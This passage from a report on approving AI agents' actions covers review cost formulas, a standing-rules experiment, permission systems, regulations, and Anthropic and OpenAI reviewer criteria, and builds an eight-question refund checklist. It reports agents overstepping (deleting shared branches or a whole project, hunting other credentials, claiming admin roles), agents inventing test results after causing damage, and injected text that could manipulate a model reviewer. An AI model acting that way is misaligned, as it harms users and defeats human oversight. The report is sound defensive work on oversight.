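- L is the loss if a harmful action runs.
- d is the reviewer's catch rate.
- c is the cost of one review.
- f is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses.
- R is the cost of a false refusal.

If the action runs without review, the average loss is p·L. With review, the shop pays c every time. It still loses p·(1 − d)·L on average from harmful requests that the reviewer misses, and (1 − p)·f·R from harmless ones that she refuses. Review is worthwhile when the total with review is smaller than p·L, which simplifies to:

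p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·R

The left side is the average loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what she costs.

In the shop, 5 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, so p is 0.5%. Suppose L is $2,000, averaged over harms ranging from a fraudulent refund to the closure of a large customer's account. A review costs $1 in staff time, the reviewer refuses one in every 1,000 harmless requests, and each false refusal costs $200 because some customers never come back. The right side is then $1 + 0.995 × 0.001 × $200, or about $1.20.

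| Catch rate | Loss prevented per request | Cost per request | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $8.00 | $1.20 | saves $6.80 |
| 13.6% | $1.36 | $1.20 | saves $0.16 |
| 5% | $0.50 | $1.20 | loses $0.70 |

The review breaks even if the reviewer catches about 12% of harmful requests. An attentive reviewer saves the shop about $6,800 a week. If she stops looking properly and catches only one harmful request in twenty, the review costs about $700 a week more than the losses it prevents, and the shop might still believe it has a safeguard.

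The false refusal rate matters just as much, and 0.1% is very optimistic. The people who reviewed every action in Yan's experiment refused about 6% of the necessary ones. At that rate, the shop's reviewer would wrongly refuse 59 customers a week. At $200 each, that would cost the shop $11,800, and her time would cost another $1,000. With a catch rate of 60%, she would prevent only $6,000 of losses, so the shop would be better off without her.

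The shop can change this by politely asking refused customers for a photograph or a bank letter instead of making the refusal final. A false refusal might then cost $10 instead of $200. The 59 false refusals would cost $590, and the review would save about $4,400 a week.

The same quantities determine when "never" is better than "ask". Blocking everything costs an average of (1 − p)·R per request, because the shop turns away every harmless request. With the original figures and a catch rate of 80%, an average request costs $10 to allow, $3.20 to ask about and $199 to block. Blocking becomes cheaper than asking only when more than about a third of the requests are harmful. If a harmful action would cost $100,000 instead of $2,000, that threshold falls to about 1%, because each harmful request the reviewer misses costs much more.

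This changes the earlier advice to refuse all refunds to a different card. Refusing cost an average of $9.50 per request. On the same assumptions, sending the requests to a reviewer with Yan's error rates would cost about $6.40 each. Yan can only achieve those rates if she has information that the recorded facts leave out, such as the bank's letter about a stolen card.

Two of the assumptions behind these calculations are doubtful. The first is that the shop knows p. At a catch rate of 80%, review is worthwhile if at least about 1 request in 1,300 is harmful. If the agent has closed 300 accounts without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, by a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases). By the same rule, the shop would need about 4,000 closures without an error to justify dropping the review.

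The other is that each request is independent of the others. If the manager adds hundreds of trivial requests and the reviewer's catch rate on the original 1,000 falls from 80% to 60%, the shop loses another $2,000 a week. The formula would leave out that loss because it counts only the time and false refusals that the trivial requests themselves cause.

### What happened when users wrote the rules

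Trigger criteria written in advance are supposed to settle some decisions before the agent acts. Yan's August 2026 experiment tested whether people would use standing rules this way. Its 113 participants were split into three groups, and all supervised the same simulated day. One group, of 34 people, approved every action.

In the second group, the model described above screened the actions for 44 people, who decided only on the ten it sent them. The 35 people in the third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

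| | Approving every action | Model screening | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the user had to decide | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model screening, but that difference was no longer reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups let most necessary actions through. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but Yan couldn't show that they saved time overall.

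Assignment to the groups was only partly random. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more and put them all in the standing-rules group to even up the numbers. These late recruits made up 19 of that group's 35 members and may have differed from the earlier participants. Without them, standing rules did slightly worse, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than approval of every action. That estimate is imprecise (9.8 to 40.2 points) because only 16 people remained in the group, but the late recruits evidently didn't create the effect.

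The result was poor mainly because the rules left most decisions to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreaching actions that the group faced, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133. So a participant had just approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

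People often chose "ask" because the categories were broad, and three of the four covered both necessary and unwanted actions. "Spend money" included the $35 airport ride that the user had asked for and a $25 lounge pass that they hadn't. A firm rule for such a category would have been wrong some of the time. Of the 16 "never" rules, ten were about private information. The other six blocked 11 overreaching actions but also 11 necessary ones.

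Broad categories can't be the whole explanation, though. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know which actions would come up, and keeping their options open probably seemed sensible. Some had said beforehand that the assistant should never do a particular thing, then set the category to "ask". When such actions came up, they approved 24 out of 56.

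This group's higher approval rate when asked is harder to explain. People who set a category to "never" saw no prompts about it, so those who did see them may already have been more permissive. But even if we count every automatic block as a refusal and every automatic run as an approval, 60% of the overreaching actions ran in this group, compared with 40% among people who approved everything themselves. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel that they had already been careful. This is a guess, because Yan didn't collect their reasons and the groups differed in several ways at once.

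Participants also couldn't tell that anything was wrong. All three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them, so a manager shouldn't judge trigger criteria by whether reviewers like them.

In the standing-rules group, only 15 overreaching actions ran without anyone being asked, so better triggers would have helped only a little unless they replaced "ask" with a firm answer. How well an "ask" rule protects the shop depends on the reviewer. In the screening group, the model sent every overreaching action to a person, and people allowed almost half of them.

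Yan proposes narrower rules, based on details such as the recipient or the amount, which the software could suggest after a user has approved several similar requests. The experiment didn't test this, but it seems promising for the shop. The participants had to write their rules for a day they hadn't seen, whereas the shop knows from its records what the agent tends to propose. It can write "never refund more than the customer paid" without blocking anything the shop wants.

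### What existing permission systems offer

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for AI agents. They looked at how a user states a rule, how the system turns it into something that software can check, and what enforces it. The proposals differ most visibly in how users state their rules:

| How the user states a rule | Proposed systems | What this might look like in the shop |
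|---|---|---|
| In plain language | 6 | "Be careful with refunds to new cards" |
| By choosing from fixed options | 5 | "Ask" for all refunds |
| By labelling data as private or public | 3 | Mark addresses as private |
| With structured conditions | 2 | Ask if the order's total refunds exceed $100 |
| With program code | 1 | A script that checks the order history |
| Not at all | 5 | The system predicts what is acceptable from the task |

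(One system accepts both plain language and fixed options.)

Rules in plain language are the easiest to write, but a model usually has to translate or interpret them, and a phrase like "be careful" can be read in many ways. Structured conditions take more effort to write but are harder to misread. Ordinary code can enforce a precise rule, and 12 of the 21 proposals enforce at least some rules without relying on a model's judgment.

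No proposal combined low effort for users, formally precise rules and predictable enforcement. This gap matters less to the shop than to someone with a personal assistant, because one shop employee can spend a day writing conditions that then apply to every refund.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four offered only fixed options, much like the ones Yan's participants had. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a model reviewer that users could switch on or off, but only for all the tools in a session at once.

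Changing a rule later was often difficult too. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users alter or withdraw a permission. Once Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, had permission to delete files in a folder, the researchers couldn't withdraw it within the app for that session, and it remained when they reopened the session from the history. These products change quickly, so it is worth testing one before choosing it, by withdrawing a permission and asking the agent to do the same task again.

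### What official texts require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, but it doesn't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The original date was 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes, but the EU postponed it, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

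The European Commission's *Article 14* contains no general list of actions that need approval. It requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Summer Yue had no reliable stop control. An organisation could apparently meet much of this requirement by monitoring an agent and interrupting it when necessary, without approving individual actions beforehand.

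The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, which is a stricter approval requirement than any in the shop. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts this duty on the companies that provide the system and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This seems right for approvals, since telling a reviewer about automation bias doesn't reduce her workload if she has 1,000 requests to get through.

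Singapore's government launched its framework in January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is guidance for organisations, and it is much more specific than Article 14 about when an action needs approval. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has asked to limit. For the riskiest actions, it suggests making the reviewer write a justification before approving or rejecting. It also advises denying an action by default in two situations for which Article 14 has no rule: when no reviewer is reachable, and when the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers.

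IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include payments and sent messages. If the shop applied these examples literally, a person would have to approve every refund and email, which is most of what the agent does. IMDA doesn't seem to intend this, since it also says continuous oversight becomes impractical at scale. It describes a more autonomous arrangement in which only payments above a set amount need approval.

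*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of five countries, takes a similar view. CISA (2026), the American agency among them, announced it on 1 May. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. Which actions are high-impact depends on the organisation. A wrong $240 refund matters little to a large retailer but could hurt a small one, so the shop has to base the $100 limit on its own losses.

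## What the approval checklist should ask

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published criteria for models that review the proposed actions of coding agents. Most of these criteria also matter to a person reviewing a refund, such as the shop's clerk.

### Two published sets of criteria

Anthropic begins with evaluation rules that require its model reviewer to judge an action by what it would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer must judge the script's contents. The reviewer also treats a chain of commands as a single action, so a harmless first step can't hide a harmful last one.

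Next come rules for reading the user's intent. Anything the agent decides to do on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. The criteria also include more than twenty block rules, in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from a stranger's project
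- bypassing a review or interfering with other people's work

Narrow exceptions allow harmless actions that match a block rule, such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* currently lists more than forty blocked actions, some as specific as deleting a test that guards a security feature.

According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a user's request can override most block rules, but only if it describes the exact action the agent is about to take. The built-in rule against sending sensitive data outside applies whatever the user has said. Anthropic explains that users who want to send such data must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

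OpenAI's reviewer for Codex uses broader categories. *Auto-review* lists four kinds of action it should block: sending private data or passwords to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and taking destructive actions that carry a serious risk of irreversible damage. The reviewer also rates the risk of each action. According to *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead when the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough authorization from the user and must not match a specific ban, and critical-risk actions never go ahead.

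*Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a reviewer's answer with separate fields for risk, authorization, outcome and reasons. The shop could use the same fields so that its records show whether a clerk refused an action because it was dangerous or because nobody had asked for it.

Both companies therefore treat danger and permission as separate matters. Both let a clear request justify some risky actions, and both keep a class of actions that no request can justify. They differ in how the reviewer reaches its answer and what it can see:

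| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How the reviewer judges danger | By comparing the action with a long list of rules | By rating the risk from low to critical |
| What the user must have said | The exact action, if an ordinary block rule applies | Enough to justify the risk, if the risk is high |
| What no request can justify | Sending sensitive data outside | Anything of critical risk |
| The agent's own messages | Hidden | Visible, except for its private reasoning |
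| The results of earlier commands | Hidden, apart from a few facts that the software adds | Visible |

A list of rules leaves less to judgment but misses actions nobody thought of. A risk rating covers new kinds of action, but two clerks could easily disagree about how much authorization is "enough". A checklist can fall between the two by asking about specific facts in terms general enough to cover unlisted actions.

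Both sets were also written for programming, so they have rules about mass deletion but no limits on spending. The refund agent mostly spends money, so the checklist also needs a question about amounts.

### The eight questions

The checklist below covers both sets of criteria and adds the missing limits. "Yes" is the reassuring answer to every question, so the clerk doesn't have to remember which questions call for a "no". "User" means the person who set the task.

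| Question | Evidence for a "yes" | An action that fails | If the reviewer can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the whole action do only what its description says? | Every step, with the real names and values filled in | Deleting a file called "~" with a command that deletes the home folder | Have the agent spell it out |
| 2. Did the user ask for this act on this target? | The user's own words, naming both | Deleting shared branches after "clean up old branches" | Ask the user |
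| 3. Can someone undo it? | A recovery method that someone has checked | Deleting personal files that have no backup | Treat it as permanent |
| 4. Does it affect only the people and things the task concerns? | A list of what it touches and who owns each item | Stopping every job on a shared computer cluster | Find the owners |
| 5. Will data go only to people who should have it? | What is leaving, where it is going, and who can read it there | Publishing an internal report on a public website | Treat the destination as public |
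| 6. Does it use only access that the agent has for this task? | The login or permission, and what it is for | Searching for other people's passwords after a login fails | Ask whoever controls the access |
| 7. Does it leave every safeguard in place? | The checks that apply, and their results | Repeating a failed software release with the check switched off | Ask whoever runs the safeguard |
| 8. Is it within the limits on amount and volume? | The running total, including this action | Emailing 4,000 customers about a fault that affected 40 | Work out the total |

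The mass email is invented, but the other failures come from real incidents or published rules. Anthropic is the source for five of them. The deleted home folder and the files without a backup come from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing people's files.

The other seven answers are of little use if the reviewer misunderstands what the action does. In the home folder case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". That character is also shorthand for the user's home folder, and the agent's command didn't mark it as an ordinary name, so the command deleted the folder. A reviewer who read "delete the file ~" could easily have approved it.

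An approver can easily be too optimistic when answering "Can someone undo it?" Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell what happened afterwards, 40% involved a permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. An approver who only believes "there's probably a backup" should therefore answer "cannot tell". Even a good recovery method may not cover the item in question. Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their files, can restore work saved to its history but not changes made since. Claude Code checks for such changes before a command that would discard them and shows the result to the model reviewer.

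When an action sends data somewhere, the destination matters as much as the action itself. Uploading the same code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the receiving project is private or public, so Anthropic's reviewer also checks the destination. The type of data matters too. Under Anthropic's criteria, confidential documents may go into a private project, but the project being private never justifies putting passwords in it. The shop could also adopt the way OpenAI (2026) sorts network destinations for its own staff. Codex can reach expected destinations freely, can't reach banned ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

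Questions 6 and 7 are about shortcuts. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer's files for other credentials. Some might have worked, but their owners could have created them for a different purpose. An agent can also ask for too much access. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account, and the model reviewer blocked it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such shortcuts: developers optimise an agent to finish its task, which creates pressure to treat safeguards as obstacles.

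Limits on amount are the easiest part to automate, and the shop's software already blocks any refund larger than the customer's payment. The clerk still needs running totals because she sees one request at a time. Forty small apology payments in a morning might each look reasonable, even if the agent has misread its instructions and is paying everyone who complains.

### What "cannot tell" should lead to

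The form should offer "cannot tell" as well as "yes" and "no", so that the clerk doesn't have to guess when she doesn't know. "Cannot tell" must never count as a "yes". The action should stay on hold while she looks up the missing fact or asks someone who would know. If neither works, she should assume the answer that calls for more caution.

Anthropic uses a model reviewer that blocks some deletions when a fact is missing. Suppose an agent proposes to delete the folder that "DIR" points to, where "DIR" is a variable, a named slot that can hold different values. If nothing in the conversation visible to the reviewer sets that value, the reviewer blocks the deletion until the user names the exact folder or the agent writes the full path into the command. Otherwise, if the variable is empty, a command to delete everything inside "DIR" can become a command to delete everything on the computer.

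The same principle works outside programming. Rivera's tutorial in *Declare the risk, in a table* covers replacement bank cards. Sending a card to an address the bank already has on file needs a medium level of checking, while sending it to one the caller has just supplied needs a high level. An address of unknown origin also needs a high level, so a missing record can't make the check easier.

An unanswered question is not evidence of harm. When OpenAI's reviewer runs out of time, the action doesn't run, but Codex is told that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The shop should make the same distinction and not tell a customer that it has refused a refund when it is still waiting for a photograph.

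A clerk who answers "cannot tell" should have to write down which fact is missing, so that it doesn't become the easy answer for someone in a hurry. This also gives the manager a list of what to fix. If clerks keep writing that they don't know whether a card belongs to the customer, the shop should add that information to the request. Anthropic similarly tells users that when its reviewer repeatedly blocks a legitimate action, the reviewer usually lacks information about their systems.

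### Why a related request is not permission

One user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a Git project. Some exist only on the user's computer, while others are on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

Deleting the branches was related to the user's request to clean up old ones, but the user hadn't said which were old or mentioned the server, and may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic's criteria would block the deletion because the request was vague and the result irreversible. On the checklist, the answer to question 2 would be "cannot tell". The agent could resolve this by showing the user exactly which branches it would delete, and where they are, before deleting anything.

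In another case, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a cluster of shared computers. The agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. The user had clearly asked for a cancellation, but the agent guessed which job to cancel. A similar name doesn't establish ownership, so the job could have been a colleague's. Anthropic does let an agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, because the session's record identifies them.

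The reviewer should check the action and its target separately. Anthropic's rule for destructive Git commands requires the user to have named both the operation and what it applies to. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

Users shouldn't have to name every step, because working out the steps is the agent's job. Anthropic tried a version of its reviewer that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions users had plainly asked for. A sensible compromise is to require more precise permission as the possible harm increases, as OpenAI's risk ratings do. The user who wanted old branches cleaned up never asked for a list of branches either, but the agent shouldn't need approval to make one.

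The model reviewer's mistakes suggest that permission is harder to judge than danger. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly classified the force-push or deletion as dangerous. It then treated something the user had actually said as permission, although the words didn't cover that action. For example, the agent force-pushed after the user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a project). In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

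This finding may rest on very few cases. Anthropic's test set contained only 52 real actions of this kind, and the reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine. A clerk might also make different mistakes from a model. But if the finding holds for people, adding more danger warnings to the form would do little good, since the reviewer already knows the action is dangerous. Making the clerk copy out the user's words that authorize the action would probably help more. She could answer "yes" only if she found a sentence that names both the act and the target.

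She shouldn't rely on earlier approvals instead. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer agents' permission requests, then surveyed 115 others. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. About a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a series of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. When a user overrules OpenAI's reviewer, the permission covers only one retry of that exact action.

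The checklist should also ask whether the user has forbidden the action. If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", Anthropic's reviewer blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the review has happened. However, the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove it, as Summer Yue thought had happened to hers. The request should show any such restriction beside the proposed action, and the software should store it where compaction can't delete it.

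In the shop, a "yes" to question 2 is necessary but not sufficient, because customers can't authorize their own refunds.

### What the reviewer has to see

A reviewer can't answer any of these questions if the request leaves out the facts. In 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an uninformative approval request was one of the causes. In their example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a single file. The approval request showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, edited it, and then searched it for both words. This one-word change could have been described in a single line.

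The request also included an option to skip future approvals for the editing command the script used. A user who chose it would have approved far more than a one-word change, because the same command can alter many other files.

Short commands can be just as uninformative. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever "setup.py" contains, so a reviewer who approves it without opening the file doesn't know what it will do. The command doesn't contain the information the reviewer needs, so clearer formatting wouldn't help.

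These reports can't show how often bad approval requests cause harm. People post about disasters, not about requests they understood, and 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses that had not yet been shown to hurt anyone. The reports are better evidence of how things go wrong. In 50 of them, for example, the agent understood the task but did too much. One user asked an agent to delete only the files the agent had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. To catch that, a reviewer needs to see a list of the files the agent plans to delete.

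Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that provides such a list. The agent works as usual, but YoloFS holds back its changes and shows the user which files the agent has added, altered, renamed or deleted. The user then accepts or discards the changes. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS can prompt the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents that could see the effects of their own commands noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still on hold, so the user could reject them.

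These results are promising for files, though they mostly show that agents can correct themselves, not that people make better decisions when they see effects instead of commands. The method also wouldn't work for payments or emails, because the shop can't carry them out first and inspect them later. The software has to work out their effects in advance, which is easy for a refund because the amount and the card determine nearly everything that will happen.

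The reviewer also needs to see the current state of the target. The same delete command is harmless if the folder is empty and disastrous if it contains a year of work that isn't saved elsewhere. A request for a $240 refund looks the same whether or not the shop refunded the order yesterday. The software should check the order's status when the clerk opens the request, because the agent may have read the order hours earlier.

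Practitioners' stated preferences fit this fairly well. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81% were more willing to grant access with clear limits, while 69% were less willing to allow deletion and 67% something that didn't match the task. Yet only 32% said they check which file a request names, and 25% focus on the command or title. Asked what they would like to see, 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity and 46% wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed. Salerno and colleagues add that an approval request should state whether and how the action can be reversed.

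But more information isn't always better. In the same survey, 42% said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time, or had too much to read. The survey also relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and the information people want may not make them more accurate. Participants in Yan's experiment felt in control while approving a large share of the overreach.

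The shop's request should therefore be short. It should start with the effect in plain words, then give the exact order and card, the order's current state, the customer's own words, and any way to reverse the payment. The full technical details can go behind a link. Ordinary software, not the agent, should fill in all of this from the shop's records, because an agent that had misunderstood the order would also describe it wrongly.

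### Whether to show the agent's explanation

An agent can usually explain a proposed action, often convincingly, so Anthropic hides the explanation from the model reviewer. Otherwise, the agent might write that the user "implicitly approved" the action earlier, or that a file definitely belongs to it, and the reviewer might approve the action on that basis. Anthropic also hides the results of earlier commands because they could include a web page or document with instructions meant to manipulate the reviewer.

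When Anthropic tested a version that could read both the agent's messages and the results, it was worse at catching overreach. This supports hiding at least one of them, but because the test added both at once, it doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's explanations.

Without this material, Anthropic's reviewer can't always tell whether the agent made something up. If an agent wants to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it on the cluster or invented it. OpenAI instead lets its reviewer read the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands. The reviewer can also look things up for itself, though it rarely does. Cunningham's change to the Codex software, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, kept the agent's justification in a labelled field of the request and stopped the software from repeating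 it elsewhere as loose text, so the reviewer can see that the justification is the agent's own claim.

The file-damage reports give some reason for distrust. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and made false statements, such as inventing test results, 11% of the time. The agents made these statements after the damage, not when seeking approval, and the reports go back to early 2024, so current agents may be more reliable. But an agent that hasn't detected its mistake can't warn the reviewer about it. In the survey, 63% of practitioners had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

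A clerk may still need the explanation, because some legitimate requests look strange without it, like the refund to a customer whose bank had replaced a stolen card. The explanation gives her something to check, but only the bank's letter justifies a "yes".

It would probably be best for the clerk to answer the eight questions from the shop's records before she opens the agent's explanation. She could then change an answer only if the explanation leads her to a record she had missed. Her first impression would come from the facts, and she would still learn about the stolen card. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests don't show whether this order works for people, but the shop could easily find out by saving her answers from before and after she reads the explanation and checking which were right more often.

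### One refund, question by question

Take the $240 coffee machine again, and suppose the customer's whole message is that it arrived broken.

| Question | What the clerk finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the whole action do only what its description says? | One payment of $240, with no other steps | Yes |
| 2. Did the customer ask for this refund on this order? | The message reports the damage to this order but doesn't ask for money back | Cannot tell |
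| 3. Can the shop undo it? | The shop could recover the money only if the customer agreed to return it | No |
| 4. Does it affect only the people and things the task concerns? | The order and the card both belong to the customer who wrote | Yes |
| 5. Will data go only to people who should have it? | The amount and card details go to the company that processed the original payment | Yes |
| 6. Does it use only access that the agent has for this task? | The agent is using the refund tool that the shop gave it | Yes |
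| 7. Does it leave every safeguard in place? | The agent asked for the full amount in one request, so the $100 check applied | Yes |
| 8. Is it within the limits on amount and volume? | The customer paid $240 and has received no earlier refund | Yes |

Going by her overall impression, the clerk would probably have approved the refund as an ordinary breakage. But the customer may want a working coffee machine, and the agent has assumed that a complaint is a request for money. The clerk can ask the customer which they would prefer and hold the refund until they reply.

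If the customer chooses the refund, the answer to question 2 changes to "yes". The answer to question 3 is still "no", because the money is just as hard to recover when the customer asked for it. The shop can't refuse every request that has a "no" on its form, or it would never refund anyone.

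## Turning the answers into a decision

If the customer asks for the refund, the clerk's form for the coffee machine will have seven "yes" answers and one "no". The shop could refuse whenever any answer is "no", add the answers into a score, or take the questions in a fixed order and stop at the first answer that decides the outcome.

An organization that chooses none of these will still get decisions, but it won't know what rule produced them. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, found this with AI models that compare two responses to the same task. They told six models which response had won on each of five criteria. The instructions were to name an overall winner only if it had lost on none of them, and not to count which response had won more. All six models got every case right when the criteria didn't conflict. In the 1,345 cases where each response had won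 on at least one criterion, they named a winner anyway between 9% and 81% of the time. In all 577 cases where a model kept the same winner after the researchers swapped the order of the responses, that winner had won on more criteria.

Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But when the instructions gave no rule for settling conflicts, even a leading reasoning model decided 29.8% of 400 such cases without stating its assumptions. These tests didn't involve approvals or people, but a clerk with seven "yes" answers and one "no" could easily go with the majority too.

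### Refusing when any answer is "no"

The strictest rule is to refuse unless every answer is "yes". It is easy to explain, and it blocks a harmful action even if only one question reveals the problem. But every question adds some false refusals.

Suppose each of the eight questions wrongly fails 3% of harmless actions, perhaps because a record is out of date or the clerk misreads it. If these errors are independent, a harmless action has a 0.97⁸, or 78.4%, chance of passing all eight. The rule therefore refuses 21.6% of harmless actions, which in the shop means 215 of the 995 harmless requests each week. At $200 each, these refusals cost $43,000. Catching all five harmful requests would save only $10,000 in total, so the shop would lose money by using the rule.

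The errors probably aren't fully independent. A customer record with missing details might fail several questions at once, so the errors would fall on fewer customers. The rule would refuse only 3% of harmless actions if the same ones failed every question, and 24% if no two errors fell on the same action. If the errors were independent, keeping false refusals at 1% would require each question to wrongly fail no more than about one harmless action in 800.

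Some questions can't work under this rule. *POLAR* (2026) presents software that checks whether an agent's action could be reversed, and one of its settings blocks any change that the software can't find a good enough way to undo. In the shop, that setting would block every refund.

A failed check matters less if it only delays the action. In *RATION* (2026), software blocks an agent's action if it breaks an explicit rule. If the action only exceeds a limit on the agent's usual behaviour, the software holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises the limit by half. This might be reasonable for the number of files an agent reads, but it would be a bad way to control refunds. A limit of $100 would rise to $150, $225 and then $337.50, so an agent that kept proposing the $240 refund would get it through after three holds, without human review.

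### Adding up a score

The shop could instead count the "yes" answers and approve any request with enough of them. This gives every question equal weight. Equal weights can predict surprisingly well despite seeming crude, as Robyn Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

Dawes compared experts' predictions with several ways of adding up the same facts. One method fitted the weights statistically to past cases, and another gave every fact the same weight. A third drew the weights at random 10,000 times but fixed whether each fact counted for or against, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the actual outcomes. The fitted weights were tested on cases that had not been used to fit them.

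| What they predicted | Experts | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient's diagnosis would be neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, with judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same students' grades, with judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

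Equal weights beat the experts in every row and the fitted weights in all but the first. Even random weights did better than the experts.

One reason is that scores with quite different weights still mostly agree. For two unrelated facts, x and y, the scores x + 2y and 2x + y have a correlation of 0.80, even though they give the facts opposite priorities. Another reason is that fitted weights partly reflect accidents in the cases used to fit them. Dawes reported that they need at least 15 to 20 past cases per fact before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. The psychiatric study, where fitted weights clearly predicted better, had 861 patients for 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score.

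By that standard the shop would need 120 to 160 past cases for its eight questions. It has far more requests than that, but only about 260 a year are harmful, so equal weights are a sensible place to start. Once the shop has more data, it could use the method in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), which is to select the few most useful facts, fit weights to them, and round the weights to small whole numbers that a clerk can add by hand.

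*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for AI models that grade other models' answers. The researchers kept the criteria fixed and tried four ways of combining the scores, some with elaborate weights. For each of the two grading models, the best method picked the better of two answers less than two percentage points more often than the worst method did.

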